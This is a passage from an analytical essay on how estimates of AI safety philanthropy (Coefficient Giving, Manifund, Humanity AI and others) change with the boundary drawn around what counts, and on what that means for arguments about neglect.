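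One way to limit the argument is to count only the part of the benefit that AI accounts for. Let *H₁* be the harm that a defence is expected to prevent in a world with advanced AI, and *H₀* the harm it would prevent without advanced AI. The share to count is then

w = (H₁ − H₀) / H₁

If early detection would prevent 3 units of harm from natural pandemics and 1 unit from engineered ones without advanced AI, and AI raises the second figure to 3, then the total harm prevented is 4 units without advanced AI (*H₀*) and 6 with it (*H₁*). The share of the grant that counts (*w*) is (6 − 4)/6, or one third, so about $5.7 million of the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio would count. The share for a flood wall would be zero, because AI doesn't make floods worse.

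This answers the objection in principle, since it gives a reason to count some of a detection grant and none of a flood wall, but it helps much less with calculating an actual total. An estimator who thought AI would raise the harm from engineered pandemics to 12 units would get a share of 73%, or $12.6 million, and nobody can show which estimator is right. The shares for different causes can also add up to more than 100%. If an attack needs both help from AI and mail-order DNA, removing either one prevents it, so someone tracking the risks of synthetic DNA could count all of the same dollars.

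A funder's reasons are easier to find out than the harms. Coefficient Giving says its biosecurity work began five years before COVID-19. It would probably pay for some respirators even if AI progress stopped. The OpenAI Foundation set up its resilience programme because of AI. It makes sense to include most of the foundation's biological grants, and a smaller share of Coefficient's, in a total of what funders will spend on the problem.

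A total for work on AI risk should exclude general biological defence. It should include model evaluations and safeguards however the grants are labelled, which means searching Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund for them. Coefficient says that fund had given more than $150 million in 2026 by September. The total should also include DNA screening when the project is aimed at AI-designed sequences or AI-assisted buyers. Masks, air cleaning and outbreak detection can go on a separate line, which would include SecureBio's detection work whether Coefficient or the OpenAI Foundation paid for it.

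## One funder's total under different boundaries

Coefficient Giving's total depends more on the boundary than any other funder's. It makes all four kinds of border grant, and by Manifund's figures it gave more than twice as much for AI safety in 2025 as the other funders in the bulletin combined. It has also published totals for some of its teams, so an estimator can compare its staff's counts with what outsiders found in the public list of grants.

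### Nine totals for two years

The smallest totals cover the technical AI safety team, which pays for research on alignment, interpretability (how a model works internally) and tests of what AI agents can do. Berger gave the team's figures for 2024 and 2025 in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving gave a broader pair of figures for its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". McAleese counted the 2024 grants from public records, and Manifund did the same for 2025. The last column below shows each total divided by the technical team's total for the same year.

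| Year | Total | What it includes | Who counted | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46m | Technical AI safety team | Coefficient Giving | 1.0 |
| 2024 | $63.6m | AI safety grants in the public database | McAleese | 1.4 |
| 2024 | $168m | Technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving | 3.7 |
| 2024 | $198m | Technical safety, security, field-building and biosecurity | Sum of two Coefficient figures | 4.3 |
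| 2025 | $157m | Technical AI safety team | Coefficient Giving | 1.0 |
| 2025 | $324.3m | Public list, Navigating Transformative AI | Manifund | 2.1 |
| 2025 | $351m | Technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving | 2.2 |
| 2025 | $409.3m | Public lists, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities | Manifund | 2.6 |
| 2025 | $474.3m | Both public lists and biosecurity | Sum of Manifund's and Coefficient's figures | 3.0 |

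The two biosecurity rows add all of the funder's biosecurity spending, including respirators, which was $30 million in 2024 and $65 million in 2025. These rows are upper bounds because only the money for AI evaluations and safeguards clearly belongs in an AI total. Including the Forecasting Fund, which has since closed, would add about $16 million to the 2025 figures.

The choice of boundary also changes AI's apparent share of the funder's giving. Coefficient directed a little over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including malaria and farm animals. The technical team's $157 million is at most 16% of that, while Manifund's figure of $409.3 million is about 41%.

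Even the AI fund's own list includes some work that isn't aimed at catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme in October 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that the "vast majority" of the work the programme funded was still aimed at catastrophic risk, and that the new name better captured the rest. If "vast majority" means nine-tenths, about $32 million of the $324.3 million falls outside the definition used here. Nobody outside the organisation can check that fraction, but this uncertainty is probably smaller than the others in the table.

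McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy spent $46 million on AI safety in 2023, and Berger gives the same amount for the technical team in 2024. The two figures are not comparable, because McAleese counted all of the funder's AI safety grants, including some for training, whereas Berger's figure covers one team. Putting them in one series would make spending look flat. McAleese's own series, which uses one method throughout, rises 38%, from $46 million to $63.6 million.

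That 38% may be too low. ARENA, MATS, FAR.AI and the FAR Labs office received about $7.6 million in 2024, but by then Open Philanthropy had moved their funding from the AI label to capacity-building. McAleese probably sorted by the funder's label, in which case he would have counted their 2023 grants and missed most of the 2024 ones.

### Where the rest of the money goes

In 2025 Coefficient's broad total was $194 million larger than its technical team's total. The capacity-building team's $150 million or more would account for over three-quarters of the difference. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the capacity-building team had 11 staff, about a third of the people making AI grants at Coefficient.

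The team's largest grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and Constellation, which runs a research centre and shared offices in Berkeley. BlueDot's three-year grant of $25.6 million was equal to about a sixth of the team's total for the year. Some of the other money went to organisations that plainly work on AI safety but that a count of technical grants leaves out. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the London Initiative for Safe AI $1,647,005 in general support in 2025 and classified the grant as capacity-building.

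The team's spending doesn't match the gap exactly, because "fieldbuilding" in Coefficient's statement may not cover everything the capacity-building team does, such as its support for effective altruism. If only nine-tenths of the team's $150 million counted as AI field-building, that would account for $135 million of the gap, and the other $59 million would have to come from somewhere else.

Part of the remainder is AI governance, meaning work on laws, company policies and international agreements about AI. A study of how to verify a treaty on AI, for example, is direct work on AI risk, although the technical team doesn't fund it. Even a narrow total should therefore include more than the technical team's $157 million.

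As a rough correction, subtracting the capacity-building team's $150 million from Manifund's $409.3 million leaves about $259 million for direct work of all kinds. The inclusive total is then 1.6 times the narrow one, compared with 2.6 times in the table. So much of the apparent effect of the boundary comes from treating technical research as the whole of AI safety. The $259 million may be too low, since some of the capacity-building money may have come from donors whose grants aren't on the public lists.

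Share counting gives a tighter range for an estimator who wants to measure what Coefficient is willing to spend on the problem. The defensible share of Coefficient Giving's Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund runs from half to nine-tenths, and adding it to the AI fund's list gives

$324.3m + 0.5 × $85.0m = $366.8m

$324.3m + 0.9 × $85.0m = $400.8m

The two ends of the range differ by $34 million, less than a tenth of either. Counting another ten percentage points of the Opportunities fund adds $8.5 million to the total, and another ten points of the biosecurity budget adds $6.5 million. The exact shares therefore matter much less than the choice of which teams to count at all.

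### Does the $351 million include AI governance?

Coefficient's broad statement mentions technical safety, security and field-building, but not governance. The omission could be deliberate or just loose wording. The three headings don't match the organisation's current funds or its old programmes. In March 2025, Berger described governance as the work of a second team within the AI programme, and capacity-building as a separate programme.

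The total must include some governance money, because Coefficient Giving's call for AI capacity-building projects covers training for people going into governance and policy, information security and the economics of AI, as well as alignment research. A fellowship for future policy staff would count as field-building. It is unclear whether the total also covers grants to governance organisations for their own research and advocacy.

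The $351 million total appears to leave out at least some governance grants. The technical and capacity-building teams together gave about $307 million in 2025, which leaves $44 million of that total for security and everything else. Subtracting the two teams' grants from the public lists leaves about $102 million. If most of that is governance, the governance grants can't all fit into the $44 million.

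But this assumes that the broad total includes every capacity-building grant. Coefficient may have counted only field-building for AI and left out most of the Opportunities fund. The $351 million would then include roughly the same work as the Navigating Transformative AI fund, including governance, and the $26.7 million above that fund's listed total would be grants Coefficient hasn't published.

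The figures for 2026 fit this second explanation better. In the spring, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient expected to make around $1 billion of AI grants that year with Good Ventures' money. In September, Coefficient said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building. If the September figure excludes governance, total AI giving for the year must be well above what Muehlhauser expected. That is possible, because his estimate left out other donors and Coefficient sped up its grantmaking over the summer, but the simpler explanation is that both figures cover roughly the same grants.

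The September announcement itself gives a further hint by naming Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, as an example of a growing grantee. Epoch received a $68 million renewal over three years on the recommendation of Muehlhauser and his colleague Catherine Brewer, who both make governance grants. This shows that the writer had governance in mind, but not that the total included it.

The $351 million figure seems slightly more likely to include governance grants than not, but an estimator shouldn't rely on that. The safest course is to use $351 million without adding a separate governance figure, which might count the same grants twice. If governance was left out, the missing amount is probably at least $58 million, the difference between Coefficient's broad total and Manifund's.

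Looking for governance grants one at a time wouldn't settle the matter, because their labels vary too. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* copies a record of two grants totalling $2,995,207 to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The record is labelled "Global Catastrophic Risks", but its description puts the grants in the funder's focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. An estimator who searched only the AI fund could miss them, depending on where they ended up after the 2025 reorganisation.

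### How fast did spending grow?

The boundary affects the total's growth as well as its size. The technical team's spending rose 3.4 times between 2024 and 2025, while the broad total rose 2.1 times.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | $46m | $157m | 3.4 times |
| Security, field-building and anything else in the broad total | $122m | $194m | 1.6 times |
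| The broad total | $168m | $351m | 2.1 times |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | 2.2 times |

The broad total's growth is an average of the growth of its parts, weighted by their size in the first year. Let *s* be the technical team's share of the broad total in 2024, *g₁* the growth of its spending and *g₂* the growth of the rest. Then

G = s·g₁ + (1 − s)·g₂

With *s* = 46/168, or 0.27, this gives 0.27 × 3.4 + 0.73 × 1.6, which is about 2.1. The technical team grew fast but started at just over a quarter of the total. The calculation assumes that the broad total includes all of the technical team's grants.

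The 2024 starting point was also unusually low. In a March 2025 letter, Berger wrote that technical spending in 2024 had been too slow, partly because the organisation had struggled to hire senior people and partly because earlier grants had disappointed it. The team then opened a call for proposals meant to give out at least $40 million within months. So some of the 3.4-fold increase is a recovery from a year that the funder regarded as a mistake. Berger put the 2024 figure at "roughly $50 million" in that letter and at $46 million a year later. Using the earlier figure, the increase was 3.1-fold.

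A single grant can change the narrow figure substantially. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. If the technical team made the grant, it was 23% of the team's 2025 total. Had staff approved it two months later, that total would have been $121 million and its growth 2.6 times. The broad total would have been 10% lower, at $315 million, and its growth 1.9 times.

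The worst errors come from comparing two years with different boundaries. Comparing the technical team's $46 million in 2024 with the broad $351 million in 2025 gives growth of 7.6 times, while comparing the broad $168 million in 2024 with the technical team's $157 million in 2025 gives a fall of 7%. Few people would make either mistake if the figures were labelled. A more likely mistake is to compare McAleese's $63.6 million for 2024 with Manifund's $409.3 million for 2025, since both are outside counts from the same funder's public records. That gives growth of 6.4 times, compared with 2.1 times for the broad total. Most of the difference arises because McAleese probably left out most capacity-building and Manifund included it.

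By the broad measure, growth is speeding up. If Coefficient commits $1 billion in 2026, its total will be at least 2.8 times the 2025 figure and about six times the 2024 figure. It committed $352 million in August alone, more than the $336 million that McAleese's survey gives for all its AI safety grants since 2017, although he used a narrower boundary.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the boundary

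Two people who classified every borderline grant the same way would still get different totals, for reasons to do with records and dates. More careful classification doesn't fix these differences, so they are worth treating separately from the boundary.

Most importantly, some grants aren't on the public lists. The technical team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025, but the list for the whole Navigating Transformative AI fund, which includes other teams' grants, has 189. Some of the missing grants probably used money from donors other than Good Ventures, who gave more than $200 million through Coefficient in 2025 across all its causes. The funder also adds grants to the lists months after making them. If the broad statement and the AI fund cover the same work, at least $26.7 million was missing from the lists for 2025.

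The lists are nearly useless for measuring spending in 2026. On 1 November they included 75 AI grants worth $240.6 million and 13 Opportunities grants worth $46.3 million. The total, $286.9 million, is less than the funder committed in August. Three grants that Manifund couldn't find account for over $240 million: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to bring other mathematicians into AI safety. An estimator who relied on the lists would report a 30% fall from 2025, although commitments were on course to nearly triple.

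Later edits have a smaller effect. The $12 million that disappeared from the Opportunities fund's 2025 total in autumn 2026 was 12% of that fund but only 3% of the two lists combined. If staff had moved those grants into the AI fund, the combined total wouldn't have changed. An estimate that adds the two lists is therefore unaffected by relabelling between them, but it still changes if staff move grants to another year or to a fund outside the two lists.

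The 2025 total also depends on whether multi-year grants are counted in full at the start or spread over their terms. FAR.AI's $28.7 million and BlueDot's $25.6 million are both three-year grants. Spreading them evenly would lower the 2025 total by about $36 million and raise the 2026 and 2027 totals by about $18 million each. Treating older grants the same way would add some of their money to 2025, so the net drop would be smaller. The broad totals count money committed, including grants meant to last more than a year, such as Redwood's new two-year, $70 million grant.

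For 2025, the choice of boundary changes the total far more than any of these effects. The technical team's total and Manifund's total differ by $252 million, compared with about $27 million for missing grants, $12 million for edits and at most $36 million for the two multi-year grants. For 2026, the reverse is probably true, at least until the funder publishes its largest grants.

### The field as a whole

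Manifund's table for 2025 allows the same comparison for the whole field. Besides funders already mentioned, it includes Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that works on AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems; the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps; and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. In the table below, only Coefficient's row changes.

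| Funder | Manifund's figures | Coefficient's technical team only | Coefficient's biosecurity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $157m | $474m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $35m | $35m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $30m | $30m |
| AISTOF | $15m | $15m | $15m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m | $6m |
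| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $1.2m | $1.2m |
| Total | $566m | $314m | $631m |
| Coefficient's share of the total | 72% | 50% | 75% |

The other funders' $157 million stays fixed, so the field's total doubles between the lowest and highest versions while Coefficient's own total triples. Coefficient's technical team's total is also $157 million, by coincidence, so on the narrowest count Coefficient gives exactly half of the money. If the narrow version also includes Coefficient's governance work, its direct work comes to roughly $259 million and the field's total to about $416 million.

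None of these is a proper narrow or inclusive total for the field, because only one funder's row changes. Narrowing the Survival and Flourishing Fund's row would make little difference, since little of its 2025 round went to border cases. Narrowing Longview's could matter more. Longview directed over $75 million in 2025 across all its causes, and Manifund counts $60 million of that as AI safety. The $314 million total includes all $60 million, and nobody has published how much of it went to training, so the total is probably too high for direct work alone. The $631 million may be too low for an inclusive total, because it includes Coefficient's biosecurity money but no other funder's.

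Some of the table's figures are uncertain, and others are missing. Manifund takes AISTOF's $15 million from a database that itemises only 9% of the fund's giving and estimates most of the rest as a single sum. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund that gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025. It also leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08 million that year, and the AI Safety Fund, whose latest round was worth over $5 million. Adding all three amounts in full would raise the total by about $42 million, or 7%.

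Overlap between rows could also make the total too high. AISTOF gave $1.75 million through Manifund's platform in 2025, and that money may be in both rows. That overlap is small, but using Coefficient's own totals could create larger ones. The public lists mostly show Good Ventures' money, while the technical team's $157 million may include grants that other donors made on Coefficient's advice. Some of those donors may also give through Longview or AISTOF, in which case the $314 million includes part of their money twice.

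Growth estimates for the whole field, like those for one funder, depend on which grants each year's total includes. Manifund's total for 2025, $566 million, is about five times McAleese's total for 2024, $111.2 million, but the two tables count Coefficient's grants differently. Using Coefficient's broad totals in both ($168 million in place of $63.6 million for 2024, and $351 million in place of $409 million for 2025) gives $216 million and $508 million, so the 2025 total is about 2.4 times the 2024 total. This ratio is still approximate, because McAleese counted government research grants and a grant programme run by OpenAI, and Manifund's table includes neither.

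Manifund's estimates for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. If only a quarter of the foundation's money were for the safety of AI models, the field's total would fall by about $188 million, more than the other funders in the 2025 table gave in total that year. Double counting will also be a bigger problem, because Manifund expects BlueDot, which Coefficient funds, to give away $11 million.

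## What the choice of boundary does to arguments about neglect

Estimates of philanthropy for AI safety in 2025 range from $314 million to $631 million, depending on which of Coefficient Giving's grants the estimator counts. People use totals like these to argue that catastrophic AI risk is neglected, or that it takes money and attention away from harms AI already causes. Both arguments depend on where the boundary is drawn, though some of their steps depend on it much more than others.

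### The neglect argument, premise by premise

The charity 80,000 Hours looks for problems that are big, solvable and neglected (*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*). For AI, the argument from neglect is that little money goes to reducing catastrophic risk, and extra money does more good where little is already being spent, so more money should go to reducing that risk.

Calling this spending "little" requires a standard of comparison. The economist Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, compares spending with what people would pay to avoid the danger. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending works well enough. In most versions of his model,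 spending at least 1% is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. In the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion, nearly 500 times the larger of the two totals above and nearly 1,000 times the smaller. Governments and AI companies also pay for safety work, so the real gap is smaller, but no decision about whether to count training grants or respirators could close it.

The choice of boundary matters more when AI safety spending is compared with spending on another cause. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on ending factory farming. AI safety received less than that in 2025 counting only Coefficient's technical team, slightly more ($416 million) counting its governance work too, and about 40% more by Manifund's count.

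The premise that extra money does more where little is spent assumes diminishing returns, because funders tend to pay for the best projects first. A simple model makes the good done, *V*, grow with the logarithm of spending, *S*:

V = k ln S, so the next dollar adds k / S

Here *k* stands for how much the problem matters and how well it responds to work. Doubling *S* halves the value of the next dollar, so someone who used $631 million for *S* instead of $314 million would value the next grant about half as much.

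But *S* should include only spending that competes for the same opportunities. If the next dollar is for alignment research, earlier alignment grants belong in *S* because they have already paid for some of the best projects. Wastewater sequencing doesn't belong, because it doesn't reduce the number of good alignment experiments that still need money. Training may even add opportunities, because a MATS cohort gives research labs more people to hire. The total for this question should therefore be narrow, but it should include the alignment research that AI companies fund themselves.

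Even a narrow total can hide differences within the field. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, but only tens on many other AI risks. A donor interested in one of those other risks would learn little about how neglected that risk is from either a narrow or a broad total.

The conclusion that more money should go to AI risk also depends on *k*. If one cause receives a twentieth as much money as another, its next dollar does 20 times as much good only if *k* is the same for both, and donors disagree mostly about *k*.

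An inclusive total is better suited to measuring how much a funder devotes to the cause. A fellowship or a stock of masks funded because of AI risk is evidence of commitment, even though it adds no alignment research.

### From Ord's estimate to the climate comparison

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing the risk from AI in 2020. That figure is now out of date, since Coefficient alone committed seven times the top of that range in August 2026.

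In a 2022 summary of 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, Benjamin Hilton put spending on safety at around $50 million in 2020 and contrasted it with the billions spent on making AI more capable. He wrote in a footnote that even $1 billion for capabilities would be around 100 times the spending on safety. That ratio is right for the bottom of Ord's range, but at $50 million it is 20. The discrepancy matters less because Hilton's range for capabilities spending was $1 billion to $340 billion.

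Hilton openly drew a narrow boundary. He counted about 300 people working directly on existential risk from AI, leaving out AI ethics, people still in training and his own work on the profile. One reader, who had spoken to many people focused on AI, found the number surprisingly low. Some of those people were probably learning the subject or supporting others' work on it, so the reader and Hilton may have been counting different groups.

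Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an advocacy letter, makes a less careful comparison. It sets about $0.1 billion for AI safety, the low end of a worldwide estimate, against the US military budget of $800 billion. Lee also gives the US AI Safety Institute's budget as $10 million. Comparing US spending on both sides would have given a ratio of 80,000 to one instead of 8,000 to one, so the mismatch weakened Lee's own argument.

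The most influential comparison is probably Coefficient Giving's. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its appeal to other donors, calls the field "profoundly underfunded". It estimates that philanthropy for climate change, $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI, which is surprisingly high, since McAleese's total for 2024 was $111 million, or $216 million if it includes Coefficient's own broad total. Coefficient didn't publish the AI figure it used. It may have known about gifts that aren't on any public list, or it may have counted more kinds of work. The appeal's examples, which include benchmarks, policy research, MATS and BlueDot's courses, suggest a broad definition of the field.

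Climate totals also depend on what is counted. 80,000 Hours puts climate philanthropy at $6–10 billion as of 2024, a third lower. The table shows how many times larger climate philanthropy is under each combination, using $600 million as the midpoint of the range that Coefficient's ratio implies for AI.

| AI safety philanthropy, 2024 | Climate at $9–15bn | Climate at $6–10bn |
|---|---|---|
| $111m (McAleese) | 81–135 times | 54–90 times |
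| $216m (with Coefficient's broad total) | 42–69 times | 28–46 times |
| $600m (implied by Coefficient's ratio) | 15–25 times | 10–17 times |

AI safety received far less than climate under every boundary, so the claim that it is relatively neglected holds, at least for 2024. But the size of the ratio depends on the boundary, and a donor who multiplied it by other numbers to estimate cost-effectiveness could be wrong by a factor of ten.

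Coefficient also told donors that it can typically find them grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This claim hardly depends on the field's total spending, because it rests on gaps that would remain even if Good Ventures doubled its giving. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient thinks are outstanding, such as some to conservative policy groups. Groups working on European policy benefit from having European funders. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give another.

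### How much AI wealth will reach "strict" AI safety?

Anyone making the neglect argument may soon have to account for much larger sums. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much of the wealth created by AI companies could reach the field. It starts with about $311 billion of gross philanthropic assets, which comes close to another writer's estimate of $370 billion when both use the same assumption about Anthropic employees. It then estimates how much of this donors could turn into cash, how much they would pay out each year, and what share would go to "strict" AI safety.

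In his base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the main holdings become easier to sell, and then stays roughly flat. All of this money comes from the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. Together these are worth about $300 billion in the model, so strict AI safety receives about 2.3% of that each year. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. A change of one percentage point in the founders' share of Anthropic changes the annual figure by $326 million, more than the narrowest total for the whole field in 2025.

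The model also gives a reason to doubt the premise that extra money does more where little is spent. Chuzeville estimated that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, and that about $20 billion would pile up by 2032 before the field caught up in 2033. He suggested that some of this money could go to capacity-building, which is one reason to think "strict" excludes capacity-building. A field can be short of money today and still have little immediate use for seven times what it can absorb.

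His post doesn't define "strict", but his baseline for 2025 is $0.22 billion. Coefficient's technical team alone gave $157 million, which would leave $63 million for all other funders and all other kinds of work. Either the boundary is very tight or the baseline is too low. The choice has a large effect on the headline:

| 2025 baseline | Funding in 2028 ($6.84bn) | Usable funding in 2028 ($0.92bn) |
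|---|---|---|
| $220m (Chuzeville's "strict") | 31 times | 4.2 times |
| $314m (Coefficient's technical team and all other funders) | 22 times | 2.9 times |
| $566m (Manifund) | 12 times | 1.6 times |

The lower two rows compare Chuzeville's forecast for strict safety with someone else's wider total for 2025. They aren't corrections to his model, since a wider boundary should raise the 2028 figures as well.

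The model may already be out of date. Manifund expects about $1.85 billion for 2026, over four times Chuzeville's figure for 2027, though much of that would fall outside a strict definition. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new fund (Reuters, *Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares*, 2026), which the July model doesn't include. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic's whole fund shouldn't be added to an AI safety total just because an AI company created it, and the same applies to the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme.

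### Comparing catastrophic risk with present harms

A comparison of spending on catastrophic risk with spending on present harms must use the same test to decide what counts as each. If training counts in one figure, it must count in the other. The two figures should also cover the same length of time and the same kind of money, either promises or grants already made.

In October 2025, Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* lists five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The examples under security are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. The announcement also mentions public worry about national security, but not extinction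 or loss of control, so most of the money would not count under McAleese's definition.

The $500 million combines a pooled fund with "aligned" grants that members make from their own portfolios. Each foundation decides which of its grants to describe as aligned, so the total depends on the funders' own labels. It can fairly be compared with another total based on labels, such as Manifund's count from Coefficient's fund pages, but not with a count of alignment research made by reading each grant.

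Few of the grants are public so far. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* covers $8 million to 12 organisations and $10 million set aside for an open call. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 million to advance AI by and for people* adds eight aligned grants worth $10 million. Leaving out the open call, that makes $18 million in named grants. The gap between the promise and the named grants makes it easy to get almost any ratio:

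| Catastrophic AI risk, 2025 | Humanity AI | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|
| $314m | $500m promised over five years | 0.6 |
| $314m | $100m a year on average | 3.1 |
| $566m | $100m a year on average | 5.7 |
| $566m | $18m in named grants | 31 |

The yearly averages compare similar periods, but both rows still compare a whole field with one coalition. Other foundations fund work on AI and discrimination, jobs or privacy, and there seems to be no published total for all of them. Until someone compiles one, a claim that catastrophic risk gets several times as much philanthropy as present harms has evidence only for the amount going to catastrophic risk.

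Spending on present harms has similar border categories. According to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), the first grantees are building "talent, evidence, public voice, and public goods", which is a form of capacity-building. The largest award, $3 million, is for AI Civics, which will bring communities together in libraries to discuss how AI should be used. If ARENA and BlueDot count as spending on catastrophic risk, AI Civics should count as spending on present harms. The Pulitzer Center's $1.5 million for journalists who report on AI also has a counterpart. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI.

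Applying the subject test to both sides also moves some grants from one category to the other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track recommended $8 million in 2026, about as much as Humanity AI's first pooled round. Any of its projects that are only about unequal access to AI would belong with Humanity AI's. Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for projects to improve health and economic outcomes in a world reshaped by transformative AI, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). These projects address neither catastrophic risks nor quite present harms, so they may need a third category.

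None of this would settle whether work on catastrophic risk takes money or attention away from work on present harms. Evidence that it takes money would be a donor who cut grants for one to fund the other. Humanity AI's founders promised new money in the same year that Coefficient doubled its AI giving, which is weak evidence against this. Grant totals don't measure attention.

### Grants that serve both aims

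Some grants can't be assigned to one side. Of the $18 million in named Humanity AI grants, about $6 million went to AI policy or governance work that might also bear on catastrophe: AI Now's work on national security ($2 million), Brookings' advice to decision-makers ($2 million), New America's work on geopolitics ($1 million), and $500,000 each to the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI. Each grant has only a one-sentence description, which is not enough to tell whether it does. Counting all $6 million as spending on catastrophic risk instead would cut the Humanity AI figure by a third but add less than 2% to the $314 million.

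The Pro-Human AI Coalition is an even more mixed case. Its co-founders include Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its work on extreme risks. The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and a grant for its joint policy work would serve all three aims.

Model evaluations are usually easier to sort, because an estimator can look at what they test. Coefficient's appeal to donors mentions Cybench, which tests for cybersecurity risks, and LAB-Bench, which companies and governments use to test for biological risks. In its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), Humanity AI asks for evaluations centred on overlooked communities and for ways to audit whether AI systems work as intended. A general auditing method might reveal both unfair lending decisions and a model that hides its intentions. But the call is limited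 to community-led work on education, labour and the arts, and it excludes projects that are only research, so it will probably fund few such methods.

A comparison needs to treat a grant that serves both aims the same way on each side. Suppose, with invented figures, that $300 million is clearly for catastrophic risk, $100 million is clearly for present harms and $50 million is mixed.

| Treatment of the mixed $50m | Catastrophic | Present | Ratio |
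|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of both | $300m | $100m | 3.0 |
| Half to each | $325m | $125m | 2.6 |
| All of it in both | $350m | $150m | 2.3 |
| All of it in catastrophic only | $350m | $100m | 3.5 |
| All of it in present only | $300m | $150m | 2.0 |

Equal treatment gives ratios from 2.3 to 3.0, while one-sided treatment stretches the range to between 2.0 and 3.5.

### Who gains from a large total?

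A large total helps a funder show commitment, while a small one helps it persuade others to join in. Coefficient has been in both positions, telling donors in October 2025 that the field was underfunded and announcing commitments of over $1 billion by September 2026. Humanity AI has a reason to prefer a large figure, and counting aligned grants helps produce one. Its members describe the money as new, but outsiders can't tell how much of it the members would have given to the same organisations anyway.

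A critic who thinks fear of catastrophe crowds out work on present harms has a reason to count every effective altruism conference as spending on catastrophic risk, while one who doubts that a funder is serious about AI risk has a reason to count only its technical grants.

The evidence that these incentives affect published figures is weak. Lee used the bottom of a range when a small number helped the case, but overlooked a figure that would have helped more. Hilton used $50 million in his summary, although $10 million would have made the problem look more neglected. Coefficient's climate comparison implied a larger AI total than outsiders could find, whereas a fundraiser would want a smaller one.

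Berger's 2025 letter is more ambiguous. He reported the technical team's growth, which was faster than the broad total's, but he was writing about that team and labelled the figure correctly. The evidence would be stronger if a funder had given two audiences different totals for the same year under the same name, but none of the figures here is an example of that.
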